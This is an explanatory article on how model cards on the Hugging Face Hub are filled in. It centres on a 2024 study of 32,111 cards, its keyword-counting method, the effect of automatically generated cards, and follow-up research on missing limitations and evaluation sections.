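# How model cards are filled in: the 2024 analysis of 32,111 Hugging Face cards

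## What model cards were meant to do, and how Hugging Face adopted them

Most model cards on Hugging Face describe how developers trained the model, but fewer than one in five have a section on its limitations, and fewer still have one on its test results. These findings come from *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), which counted the sections in 32,111 cards.

A model card is a short document that developers publish with a trained AI model to describe its uses, testing, training and limits. The Hugging Face Hub, a website run by the company Hugging Face, lets developers publish models for others to download, each in its own repository (a folder of files with a record of every change). Liang and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, studied the Hub's model cards as they stood on 1 October 2022. They published the peer-reviewed version of their study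 in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in June 2024 as *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*. In it, they disclosed that two of the eight authors worked for Hugging Face.

### The original proposal

Nine researchers, eight of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019. They objected that developers were releasing models with very little information about where they fail. Organisations were already using such models in health care, hiring, education and policing, and faults emerged only after deployment, when the people affected complained. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionate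 errors on darker-skinned women, which someone choosing a model had no way of learning in advance.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed a record of one or two pages to go with every released model. It had nine sections:

- Model Details: who built the model, when, which version and type it is, its licence, and how to cite it.
- Intended Use: the uses and users the developers had in mind, and the uses they rule out.
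- Factors: the groups of people, instruments and surroundings that might change how well the model works.
- Metrics: which measures of performance the developers chose, and why.
- Evaluation Data: what they tested the model on.
- Training Data: the same for the training set, or at least its make-up by group where the data are confidential.
- Quantitative Analyses: the results, split by the chosen factors.
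- Ethical Considerations: sensitive data, possible harms, and what the developers did about them.
- Caveats and Recommendations: anything left over, such as groups missing from the test data.

Four of these (Factors, Metrics, Evaluation Data and Quantitative Analyses) support disaggregated evaluation, in which developers report test results separately for different groups or conditions instead of as one average. An average can be high even when a model performs poorly for a small group. For example, if a classifier is right about 95% of the time on 900 people and 60% of the time on another 100, its average accuracy is 91.5%.

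Mitchell and colleagues drew on precedents from car safety and drug testing. Crash-test dummies with typically female characteristics came into use only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drug trials with only male participants had led to overdoses in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring trial results broken down by age, race and gender.

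They also wanted results for combinations of groups, and cited a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors to explain why. The judges reasoned that a company that hired many women as secretaries and many Black people as factory workers could not be discriminating against Black women. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so separate tallies by sex and race would have missed the problem. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues, 2021), which has two authors from Hugging Face, also treats evaluation by population subgroup as the proposal's focus.

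### The smile detector

Mitchell and colleagues wrote an example model card for a classifier that detects whether a face in a photograph is smiling. Its training and test photographs came from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures.

The Intended Use section listed light applications, such as putting cartoon smiles on pictures, describing images to blind people and finding the smiling shots in a collection, with younger audiences particularly in mind. It ruled out emotion detection because the people who labelled the photographs had judged physical appearance, not feeling. The Factors section named eight things that might change the error rate: gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. Only gender and age could be tested, and even those labels were third parties' guesses from the pictures.

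The card has four error rates. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the classifier labels smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it labels unsmiling. The false discovery rate is the share of faces labeled smiling that are actually unsmiling, and the false omission rate is the share of faces labeled unsmiling that are actually smiling. All four were between 0.04 and 0.14. Mitchell and colleagues plotted each rate by gender, by age and by both together, with 95% confidence intervals, but did not print a number for each group.

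The plots showed a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, which means that a larger share of the older men the classifier labeled as smiling were not smiling. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the classifier missed more of their smiles.

A group's false discovery rate depends on how often its members smile as well as how accurately the classifier reads their faces. Suppose a hypothetical classifier wrongly flags 5% of unsmiling faces and catches 90% of smiling ones in every group. About 5% of its "smiling" labels will be wrong in a group where half the people are smiling, and about 14% where only a quarter are. A high rate for older men might therefore mean that they smile less often in the photographs, that the classifier reads their faces badly, or both, and readers need the other rates to tell which. Mitchell and colleagues advised developers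 to list all four rates, mainly because different people care about different mistakes. For example, the operator of a surveillance system worries about missing someone, while the people under surveillance worry about false alarms.

Based on these results, "Model Cards for Model Reporting" advised that the classifier might work poorly for a diverse audience and would be most useful where finding a smile matters more than ruling one out, as in software that picks out "fun moments". Further training on pictures of older men might make its performance more even across groups. For lack of data, the example card covered only two of its eight factors. Its Caveats section stated that the test did not cover race or skin type, although earlier research had found disproportionate errors there, and that the gender labels allowed only two values. It added that an ideal test set would also have labels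 for skin type, camera and surroundings.

Mitchell and colleagues' second example was a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, part of a moderation service called Perspective API. They tested two versions by swapping different identity terms into artificial sentences. Version 1 performed poorly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", as some users had already found, while version 5 was much more consistent across terms. They took this as a reason to update the card at every release. They also thought that routinely writing cards at launch might have helped the team catch some of the bias earlier.

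### What the authors expected

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that cards would work partly through the market. If cards became standard, people choosing a model could compare fairness as well as accuracy. Developers would have an incentive to write cards because better-informed users could find the model that suited their purpose. Mitchell and colleagues also expected policymakers to read cards to learn how a system might fail, and thought people affected by a model's output might use its card to seek a remedy. They had no trial to support these expectations, and left the question of how readers interpret cards to future research.

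They were more guarded about whether cards would be accurate. They wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, whether deliberate or accidental. They therefore called cards one transparency tool among many, alongside outside audits, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and better ways for users to report problems. They also acknowledged that test sets suitable for disaggregated evaluation were "not yet common".

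Mitchell and colleagues intended a card to accompany a model only after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits of release outweighed the risks. The card was to be the last step of an organisation's internal process.

### Adoption on the Hub

Hugging Face adopted the name, the purpose and much of the content of model cards, but used them on a website where individuals publish models as freely as companies do. It first kept its cards together in the repository of Transformers, its software library, and then moved each card into its model's own repository, according to *About the Model cards category*, a notice on the company's forum. Schölzel (2024), in *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub*, dates the move to December 2020.

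Software developers customarily introduce a project in a file called README, and the Hub displays a model repository's README as its model card. Hugging Face's documentation, *Model Cards*, recommends that the file describe the model, its intended uses and limitations, its training, its datasets and its evaluation results, and refers readers to the 2018 paper for biases and ethical considerations. But the Hub counts any README as a model card, whether it is one line or ten pages long, while Mitchell and colleagues used the term for a document with particular contents.

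Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, a lesson in its online course, tells developers that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models" but encourages them to fill in as many sections as they can. More than half the repositories in the 2022 snapshot had no card. Nobody checks a card's content before it appears. Hugging Face's *Model cards now live inside each huggingface.co model repo* explains that people with write access to a repository can edit its card directly, and Liang and colleagues point out that cards have no equivalent of peer review. The Hub's software reads the metadata at the top of the file, such as the licence and language, and uses it for search filters, but this does not check what the developer wrote below.

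The policy is much the same in 2026. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends a comprehensive card that covers limitations and biases, and offers a button that imports a template full of placeholders for the developer to replace. Hugging Face had already used placeholders in its template for dataset documentation. McMillan-Major and colleagues explain that they put "More Information Needed" under that template's headings in the hope that authors or other users would supply the text later.

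Hugging Face's largest effort to improve cards was the *Model Card Guidebook*, released in late 2022. It was written by Ezi Ozoani, Marissa Gerchick and Margaret Mitchell (the first author of the 2018 paper, by then at Hugging Face). The guidebook introduced a new template, an annotated version with instructions for each field, and a writing tool for people who do not program. It also included a study of users, who said the section on bias, risks and limitations was the hardest to write. Schölzel dates the release to 20 December 2022 in one passage and 12 December in another. The change history of Hugging Face's *Model_Cards_Writing_Tool* (2022) starts on 3 October.

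All of these dates fall after the snapshot, the closest by two days. The developers whose cards Liang and colleagues counted wrote them without the guidebook, so the count cannot show whether the guidebook helped.

Those developers did have older guidance. One user published an unfilled copy of what appears to be Hugging Face's template from 2020, with headings for model description, intended uses and limitations, how to use, limitations and bias, training data, training procedure, evaluation results, and a citation. A developer who started from this template and left out limitations or evaluation had therefore been prompted to include them. The template had no heading for environmental impact.

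### From nine sections to seven

Liang and colleagues looked for seven sections: Training, Evaluation, Uses, Limitations, Environmental Impact, Citation and How to Start. They based the list on the 2018 paper and on Hugging Face's guidelines, citing the guidebook as it stood in May 2023, so they measured older cards partly against newer advice. The table matches the two lists by content because few section titles are the same.

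| Section proposed in 2018 | Nearest section in the 2024 count | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Citation; Training, for the training method | Developer, date, version, licence |
| Intended Use | Uses | Little |
| Factors | None | The whole section |
| Metrics | Evaluation | The reasons for choosing a measure |
| Evaluation Data | Evaluation | A separate check that the test data are described |
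| Training Data | Training | The make-up of the data by group |
| Quantitative Analyses | Evaluation | Results by group and by combination of groups |
| Ethical Considerations | Limitations, in part | The developers' account of what they considered |
| Caveats and Recommendations | Limitations | Little |
| None | Environmental Impact | |
| None | How to Start | |

The two added sections suit a site where people download models. How to Start usually contains code that runs the model, and Environmental Impact covers the electricity used and carbon emitted in training.

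Most of what was lost is disaggregated evaluation, and the way Hugging Face built its new template may help explain why. According to Hugging Face's *THE LANDSCAPE OF ML DOCUMENTATION TOOLS*, the team went through the cards of language models in order of downloads, grouped the sections that recurred, and adopted the most common headings, mostly from the 200 most downloaded models. They also took guidance from the card for Bloom, a large open language model. A template made this way reflects what popular cards already contained. If few of them reported results by group, that section was unlikely to get a main heading.

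Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* keeps Factors as a subheading under Evaluation. Hugging Face advises developers there that they should ideally split their results by task, domain and population subgroup, but acknowledges in the same paragraph that people mostly use the section to report aggregate benchmark scores.

The seven-section list does not include that subheading. A card with a single average accuracy figure can count as having an Evaluation section, just as the smile detector's card would. The filled-in rate for Evaluation is the share of cards in which Liang and colleagues detected such a section, so it does not measure how many developers did what Mitchell and colleagues mainly asked of them.

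## How the study counted sections, and which ones it found

Developers on the Hub choose their own headings, so Liang and colleagues used keywords to decide which of the seven sections each card contained. The filled-in rates depend on how well that sorting worked. Their February 2024 preprint describes the method in the most detail. The journal version adds several comparisons between groups of cards.

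### From repositories to sections

Liang and colleagues first listed every model on the Hub through Hugging Face's software library. On 1 October 2022 there were 74,970 repositories from 20,455 accounts. The total was growing by 3.16% a week, a rate that doubles it in 22 weeks, so about half the repositories were less than five months old. Recent uploads therefore heavily influence any average over the whole Hub.

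The study found a card in 32,111 repositories, which belonged to 6,392 accounts. That is 42.8% of repositories. The preprint's text gives 44.2%, but a figure caption gives 42.8%, which matches the counts. Although most repositories had no card, those with one accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers removed tables, code, links and images from each card, leaving plain text. They then searched both the headings and the text beneath them for keywords. Searching the text helps when a heading doesn't reveal the section's topic. For example, AutoTrain, a Hugging Face tool that builds models for its users, writes a section headed "Model Trained Using AutoTrain" that reports the carbon dioxide emitted in training. A search for "CO2" and its variants in the text puts that section under Environmental Impact.

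This method gave a topic to 89.51% of sections. Liang and colleagues took this as evidence that it was reliable, but the figure includes any sections given the wrong topic. The preprint reports no comparison with labels assigned by human readers, so the error rate is unknown. The method could undercount a topic or overcount it. A developer might describe a model's faults under "Known issues" without using any of the keywords, while the card of a model that sorts news about climate policy might mention CO2 without reporting the model's own emissions.

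### The filled-in rates

The table gives the rates for all cards and for the top-100 cards, which are the cards of the 100 most downloaded models that have one. The card counts are calculated from the percentages and rounded, except for the 639, which Liang and colleagues report directly.

| Section | All cards | Number of cards | Top-100 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 23,900 | 81% |
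| Limitations | 17.4% | 5,600 | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 4,900 | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 4,600 | 67% |
| Environmental Impact | 2.0% | 639 | 9% |

Liang and colleagues charted the rates for Uses and How to Start but did not give the numbers in their text. They reported that Training had the highest rate of the seven sections and that the other four in the table had the lowest, so both missing rates must lie between 17.4% and 74.3%.

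All these percentages exclude repositories without a card. About 5,600 cards had a detectable Limitations section, which is 17.4% of cards but only 7.5% of the 74,970 repositories. Most of the other repositories had no card.

The sections that existed were usually short. Among the 1,000 most downloaded models with cards, the average Training section had 168 words and the average Environmental Impact section had 68. The preprint gives the average for Limitations as 151 words in one place and 161 in another.

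### Popular models and organisations

Popular models have longer cards. Cards for the top 100 models averaged 521 words, compared with 384 for the top 1,000 and 191 for all cards. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Learning From the Best*. When they ranked Hub models by downloads in February 2026, the median card length was 451 words for popular models and 234 for unpopular ones.

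The filled-in rates also rose with popularity, but very unevenly. The Training rate hardly changed: among the top 1,000 cards it was 71.0%, slightly below the rate for all cards. Compared with all cards, the top 100 had more than twice the Limitations rate, three times the Evaluation rate, and more than four times the Citation rate. Liang and colleagues connect the high Citation rate to the academic origins of many popular models. Even among the top 100, 61 cards had no Limitations section that the method could detect. These figures don't establish that a fuller card attracts downloads, which Liang and colleagues examined in a separate experiment.

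*Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* also reports a stricter measure, the share of cards with every recommended section, which was 20% for the top 100 and 10.2% for the top 500. These figures seem inconsistent with the table, because if only 9 of the top-100 cards had an Environmental Impact section, at most 9 could have had all seven sections. The 20% must therefore be based on a shorter list of sections or a different rule for detecting them.

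The journal version also separates organisations' accounts from individuals' accounts. Organisations followed the recommended structure more closely and were more likely to include a Limitations section. The difference appeared across groups of models with different download counts, so the popularity of organisations' models does not fully explain it.

### Changes over time

To measure trends, Liang and colleagues ran a linear regression for each section, with time in weeks as a predictor. They controlled for the model's category, such as audio, computer vision or language, because the mix of models on the Hub was changing. Two sections became more common:

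- Training, by 0.23 percentage points a week
- Environmental Impact, by 0.02 points

The other five became less common:

- How to Start, by 0.31 points a week
- Limitations, by 0.28 points
- Citation, by 0.17 points
- Evaluation, by 0.08 points
- Uses, by 0.07 points

A fall of 0.28 points a week is about 15 points a year, which is large for a section that only 17.4% of cards had at the end. A quarterly chart in the journal version also shows the share of cards with a Limitations section falling between 2020 and 2022.

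The cards all came from a single snapshot, so the regression appears to compare older cards with newer ones rather than track developers' edits to the same cards. People had had more time to complete the older cards, which might explain part of the decline.

Liang and colleagues interpreted the trend as "an increasing reluctance to address the limitations of models". Another possible explanation is that software wrote a growing share of the cards, while developers who wrote cards by hand went on much as before. The study's regression did not control for how a card was produced.

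### Cards written by software

The Transformers library includes a program called Trainer that trains a model and can then write a card for it. Trainer wrote the card for a Hugging Face model named *no_need_to_name_this*, using a version of Transformers that predates the snapshot. Under "Training procedure", the card lists the learning rate, the batch size, the random seed, the optimiser and the number of passes through the data. It describes the dataset as unknown. Under "Model description", "Intended uses & limitations" and "Training and evaluation data", it has only the placeholder "More information needed". A comment for the developer, in the file but invisible on the web page, reads "You should probably proofread and complete it, then remove this comment."

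The code that produces these cards explains the imbalance. In a later version of Transformers, it still printed those three headings with the placeholder for every model. Trainer fills in the training settings automatically from the run, but it leaves the limitations to the developer, who has to think about the model to describe them.

A keyword count would find a Training section in such a card, but it is less clear how it would classify "Intended uses & limitations". If a keyword in the heading was enough, an empty section could have counted as Uses, as Limitations or as both. Liang and colleagues do not mention placeholders, and their description of the method does not settle how they treated them. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), a companion study of dataset documentation by three of the same researchers, counted a card as meeting the standard only if each of its main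 sections had content. The team was evidently aware of the problem, but it may have used a different rule for model cards.

Trainer's empty "Intended uses & limitations" headings probably did not count as Limitations in most cases, though they may have counted as Uses. Liang and colleagues used software to group similar sentences into themes, and found sentences about hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) in 39.5% of Training sections, or about 29% of all cards. If two-thirds of those cards came from Trainer and kept its headings, nearly 20% of all cards would have had an "Intended uses & limitations" heading from this source alone. A rule that accepted bare headings would then have pushed the Limitations rate above the 17.4% they found. The two-thirds is an assumption, because the preprint does not report how many cards Trainer generated.

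Two example sentences in the preprint are direct evidence that the sample included Trainer's text. For hyperparameters, the most common theme in Training sections, the preprint gives the example "The following hyperparameters were used during training," which is word for word the line Trainer puts above its list of settings. An example for evaluation results begins "It achieves the following results on the evaluation set", which is also Trainer's wording. Liang and colleagues drew the examples at random from each group of similar sentences, so the template's wording was probably common, but there are too few examples to estimate how common.

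Liang and colleagues counted how many of the 639 Environmental Impact sections came from software. They found that 542 matched text inserted by two Hugging Face tools (374 from AutoNLP and 168 from AutoTrain). The other 97, on 0.3% of all cards, had some other origin. Liang and colleagues welcomed the tools because they make developers more aware of emissions. But the share of cards with the section, 2.0%, mostly reflects how many people built their models with AutoNLP or AutoTrain rather than how many decided to report emissions.

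Automatic cards could also have pulled the other rates down. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cards, 60% have a Training section and 30% have a Limitations section. Adding 1,000 cards from Trainer, all with training settings and none with anything on limitations, would raise the Training rate to 80% and lower the Limitations rate to 15%, even if nobody who writes cards by hand had changed their habits.

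This explanation is an inference, but it fits the trends fairly well. Trainer's template has no citation and no code for running the model, and both Citation and How to Start fell quickly. The template does have a heading that mentions uses and often a line of evaluation results, and Uses and Evaluation fell least. An influx of hobbyists with little interest in documentation could have caused some of the same declines. Trainer adds the tag "generated_from_trainer" to a card's metadata, so researchers could test the explanation by recalculating the rates without the tagged cards.

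Later data suggest that there are enough such cards to matter. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) searched the cards of 1.86 million models on the Hub for the phrases "automatically generated" and "generated automatically". About 30% of derivative models, meaning those adapted from an existing model, had one of the phrases in their cards. The second phrase appears in Trainer's hidden comment, so the search would have missed cards whose developers followed the comment's instructions and deleted it.

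### Results in tables

Removing tables before the search creates a different problem, mainly for Evaluation, because developers often report test results in a table. Trainer also puts the scores from each round of testing during training into a table, under the heading "Training results". Once the table is removed, only the heading remains, and a keyword search would classify it as Training.

A card with the heading "Evaluation" above a table probably still counted as having an Evaluation section, because the heading was kept. A card with a table but no other text under "Benchmarks" may not have counted, so the true Evaluation rate could be somewhat higher than 15.4%. The undercount may be larger for popular models, because Wu and colleagues found that the cards of frequently downloaded models tend to contain more tables.

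Removing the tables has a more certain effect on what the sections appear to contain. It makes Evaluation sections look shorter than they are, and an analysis of the remaining sentences misses any scores that appeared only in a table. A table with one row for each group of people is also the obvious way to present a disaggregated evaluation, so the method was poorly suited to finding the results that Mitchell and colleagues most wanted developers to publish.

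## What the limitations and evaluation sections say, and why most cards lack them

Liang and colleagues also used topic modelling to study what developers wrote in the sections they filled in. They split each section into sentences and used software to convert each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A clustering program then grouped sentences with similar numbers and picked out each group's most distinctive words. Some groups were too narrow to be useful. For example, sentences about two collections of training text formed separate groups. The researchers merged such groups and named the resulting themes by hand.

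### Themes in the sections

The table gives the share of sections with at least one sentence on each theme. The percentages exclude cards that lack the section, and one section can count towards several themes or none.

| Section | Theme | All cards | Top-100 cards | Example from a card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Limits of the data | 30.1% | 51.4% | A model trained on biomedical text may do worse in other fields |
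| Limitations | Limits of the model | 27.2% | 54.0% | A summariser may leave out anything after the first 1,024 tokens |
| Limitations | Disclaimers | 11.6% | 89.2% | "It should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool." |
| Evaluation | Test data | 37.8% | 51.9% | "Canadian manifestos between 2004 and 2008 are used as test data." |
| Evaluation | Results | 26.9% | 88.8% | An overall accuracy of 82% on the test set |
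| Uses | The model's task | 58.2% | 82.1% | The developer intends the model for detecting objects of any kind |
| Uses | Instructions | 25.2% | 64.3% | Speech input needs a sampling rate of 16 kHz |
| Uses | Misuse | 8.1% | 44.6% | "The model is not designed for critical decisions" |

Because so few cards have a Limitations section, only about 5% of all cards mention limits of the data, and slightly fewer mention limits of the model. The shares of Limitations sections that cover each of the three themes add up to 68.9%, so at least 31% of these sections cover none of them. The preprint does not describe what those sections contain.

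The top-100 percentages for Limitations correspond to 19, 20 and 33 out of only 37 sections, slightly fewer than the 39 in the main count, so a single section changes a percentage by nearly three points. The difference in disclaimers is still too large to be due to the small sample. Liang and colleagues suggest that disclaimers are common on the Hub because anyone can download and use a model.

A disclaimer is less useful to a reader than a specific limitation. A developer could write "This model is intended for demonstration purposes only" on any card without running a test, and the reader wouldn't learn which inputs the model gets wrong. The warning about 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) describes a particular failure, which a user can respond to by splitting long documents. Some sentences about data are nearly as vague as disclaimers, such as one warning that the training text "may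 contain all sorts of biases" without naming any. None of the preprint's nine example sentences for Limitations includes a measured error rate.

Liang and colleagues found that developers tended to report averages over a whole test set in their Evaluation sections. The researchers did not count how many developers reported results by group. Barely a quarter of Evaluation sections had a sentence about results, but this leaves out scores that appeared only in tables.

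Published results may also be too favourable. *Model Hubs and Beyond* evaluated 500 Hugging Face models that classify the sentiment of text and reported that about 88% of their authors overstated performance in the model card.

### Difficulty and effort

One explanation for the missing sections is that they are hard to write. In a survey described in Hugging Face's *User Studies*, part of the 2022 guidebook, respondents ranked the sections on uses and on limitations and risks as the hardest to write, although they ranked limitations second among the sections they would read first.

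The survey had only eight respondents. Two were machine-learning engineers, and the others included a regulatory lawyer, an executive assistant and a research intern. Their ranking is worth investigating further, but it cannot show how developers on the Hub generally feel.

In the comments printed in Hugging Face's *Appendix* to the guidebook, one respondent complained that good cards "are time consuming to create". Another, asked what they disliked about model cards, answered "writing them lol bless you". Hugging Face concluded that a card benefits from several authors, because usually only the developers know the technical details, and people who work on ethics are better placed to write about ethical considerations. Someone who publishes a model alone may have no colleague who works on ethics.

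Developers may also not know what to write. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Uncertainties*, interviewed 17 developers who had documented generative AI models on open platforms. They were unsure which properties of a model they could measure, whether existing benchmarks captured its risks, and who should document bias when one developer adapts another's model. Earlier interviews inside companies had mostly found people who knew what to document but lacked time or support. The new evidence applies best to recent models that can do many tasks, because a developer who trained a sentiment classifier in 2021 had a much clearer idea of what to test.

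In their 2024 study, Liang and colleagues report that a detailed card took about 40 minutes to write. One co-author, a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research, wrote cards for 42 models for an experiment on downloads, and they averaged 597 words each. The average account in the snapshot had 3.7 models, so documenting all of them at that speed would take about two and a half hours.

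But 40 minutes is an estimate for a practised writer summarising what is already known about a model. It leaves little time for new tests. A developer who wants to report error rates by age or dialect must find test data with those labels, run the model on it and analyse the results, which could take days.

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in their software. It found that time pressure and technical complexity contributed to incomplete documentation. Even so, 47.5% of the publishers rated documentation critical when they chose a model themselves. Only about 7% of invited publishers took part, however, and people who answer a survey about documentation may care about it more than most.

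### Documentation as an afterthought

Developers who have time to write a card may still start it too late. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, reviewed public model documents and concluded that documentation seems to be "an afterthought at best". They argue that developers should begin the card while building the model. At that stage, a heading about affected groups can still prompt them to collect different data or plan another test.

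To encourage this, they built DocML, an extension for JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write and run code. DocML shows a model card's sections beside the code, with a short description of each and links to good examples. It also connects sections to the code they describe and warns users about empty sections when they export the card.

Bhat and colleagues tested DocML with 16 people, randomly split into two groups of eight. Both groups learned about model cards beforehand, but only one received the tool. Each participant got a data-science project with an incomplete card that contradicted the code in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the card, and another 20 to build a new model and document it.

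Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity as inputs, and nobody in the other group did. This is weak evidence that DocML helped, because if it made no difference, all three would still land in the DocML group one time in ten. A technical fault also kept one of the three from using DocML until the end of the second task.

DocML did not make the cards more accurate. People with the tool corrected 9 of the 24 errors in their group's cards, and people without it corrected 10. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory test is weak evidence of whether reminders work in ordinary use, since they had just reminded everyone about model cards. The result is consistent with their argument about timing, but testing that argument properly would require following developers over several months.

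### Competition and disclosure

Developers may also have reasons to keep quiet about a model's faults. In *Responsible AI in the OSS* (2025), Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues examined whether models that score well in public competitions have cards that discuss risks. They used the first edition of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran from May 2023 to June 2024 and ranked language models by their average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

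Among 789 models on the leaderboard, those with higher accuracy were less likely to have a section on risks. An increase of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with 53.4% lower odds of having one, after adjusting for characteristics such as the size of the model and of the developer's team. About 8.7% of these models had such a section. For a typical model, that drop in odds would reduce the probability to about 4%.

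Chakraborti and colleagues take this as a sign that competition on performance can undermine accountability. That is plausible, but only about 69 of the 789 cards documented risks. The study was also observational, so people who enter competitions may have been less interested in documentation from the start.

They also analysed a larger set of models with published training data. The abstract gives its size as 7,902, but the regression used 7,092, so the abstract probably transposes two digits. In this set, models with a reported evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of having a section on risks. Developers who test their models may have more to say about how the models fail, or conscientious developers may fill in every section. The data give some support to the second explanation, because models with reported carbon emissions had nearly nine times the odds of documenting risks, and measuring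 emissions does not reveal a model's errors.

### Do better cards attract downloads?

Liang and colleagues used the 42 new cards to test whether better cards bring in more users, which would give developers a practical reason to write them. They chose models that were among the 5,000 most downloaded, dated from 2021 or 2022, and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. They uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 in the week of 14 November. For comparison, they selected 92 similar models at random and left their cards unchanged.

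They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the upload, using difference-in-differences. This method subtracts the change in the untreated group from the change in the treated group, which removes any trend that affects both. Their equation was:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × Treated + β₂ × After + β₃ × Treated × After

"Treated" is 1 for a model with a new card and 0 for a control. "After" is 1 for the weeks after the upload and 0 for the weeks before. The other terms are:

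- Y: a model's weekly downloads divided by its own average before the upload, so 1.10 means a rise of 10%.
- β₀: the controls' average before the upload, which is 1 because of that division.
- β₁: the difference between the two groups before the upload, which is 0 for the same reason.
- β₂: the change among the controls.
- β₃: the additional change among models with new cards, which is the estimated effect of the cards.

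In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for controls, so β₃ was −0.002, which is close to zero. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% for models with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%). The preprint reports no significant change for the controls but does not give the figure, so the effect of the cards is 29.0% minus an unknown amount. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

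Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving hid an effect in the first batch, because people download fewer models over the holiday regardless of card quality. This explanation is unconvincing. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November in 2022, which seems to be within three weeks of both uploads. The controls went through the same holiday, and the method subtracts the change in their downloads. There was also no slump in the first batch, where the controls' downloads rose slightly.

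Chance is a simpler explanation for the difference between the batches. The second batch had only 16 models, so one model whose downloads tripled would raise the average by 12.5 percentage points. The researchers name the small sample as a possible cause and call for larger randomised studies.

The preprint's abstract mentions a moderate link between new cards and downloads. The abstract of *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* omits it, and the experiment appears only in the extended data and supplement. The caption there still calls the effect moderate, but the two batches differ too much to support that description.

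Even a clear increase would not have shown that developers gain from admitting limitations, because each new card added several kinds of information at once and users may have been attracted by the instructions instead. Later work on popularity has not separated the effects of limitations and instructions either. Wu and colleagues measured card length and whether cards contained links or code, but they acknowledge that these measures cannot distinguish a long card from one that explains limitations and responsible use.

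### Cards drafted by language models

If effort is the main obstacle, software could write the first draft. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) describes MCGenie, which drafts cards from the files in a model's repository and any associated paper. Toma and colleagues tested it on 48 popular Hugging Face models that already had long cards, and used other language models to check the drafts against the source files.

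The checkers found no errors in 26 of the 48 drafts (54%). The other 22 each had one to three incorrect sections. Most errors were mismatches with the cited files, such as a wrong dataset size, but about 23% were speculation. In one case, MCGenie inferred a model's language specialisation from its name.

MCGenie recovered some information that developers had left out of their cards. For example, 19 of the original cards didn't mention out-of-scope uses, compared with 16 of its drafts. It did worse on caveats, which were missing from 12 drafts but only 3 of the originals. The associated paper mattered most. When Toma and colleagues withheld it for the 26 models that had one, 14 of the new drafts had no caveats. Results for combinations of groups, such as older women, were missing from 44 of the original cards and 41 of the drafts.

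A larger test, *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), had a similar outcome. It assembled 2,541 sets of documents, each with a paper, its code repository and its Hugging Face page. Ten language models wrote model and dataset cards from the papers alone, and *MetaGAI* compared these drafts with reference cards based on all three sources. On average, the drafts covered more than 70% of the expected fields on explicit matters such as model details and performance, but fewer than half of those on abstract matters such as ethical considerations.

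Language models wrote the reference cards, and people checked a sample. While preparing the cards, Zhang and colleagues noticed that three models agreed closely about ethical considerations, mainly because the sources contained so little on the subject. They recommend treating generated cards as drafts for a person to review. Most of the systems they tested were small or inexpensive, so stronger models may well find more of what the documents contain.

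A language model cannot recover a test result that nobody produced, however carefully it reads, but it can suggest likely weaknesses from general knowledge. For example, it might warn that a speech recogniser trained on American audiobooks may struggle with Scottish accents. The warning could well be right, but readers would not learn whether the error rate is slightly higher or three times as high. Hugging Face's card-writing tool has a similar weakness. According to Hugging Face, it offers developers ready-made text on bias, risks and limitations, based on popular cards for the same type of model. Developers can use this text to fill an empty section without anyone having examined the model.

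Measuring a limitation requires running the model on suitable examples. An AI agent that can execute code could do much of this work, but MCGenie and the systems in *MetaGAI* only read documents. The agent would also need test data with labels for the relevant groups, and Mitchell and colleagues described such data as uncommon when they proposed model cards.

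## Whether other counts find the same gaps

Other researchers who examined model cards also found plenty of information about training and little about limitations. The share of cards they found discussing limitations or risks ranges from under 1% to 75%, mostly because they sampled different parts of the Hub and used different criteria for what counts as discussing a risk.

### The share of models with a card

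*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) covers all 55,280 models that were on the Hub on 4 July 2022, three months before the snapshot that Liang and colleagues used. Of these, 21,902 (39.6%) had a card that was not empty, close to the 42.8% in the October snapshot.

By 2025 the share of models with a card had risen to 67.0%, according to Laufer and colleagues, who collected 1,247,149 cards from 1.86 million models. The number of models without a card also rose, from about 43,000 to more than 600,000, because the Hub grew so fast.

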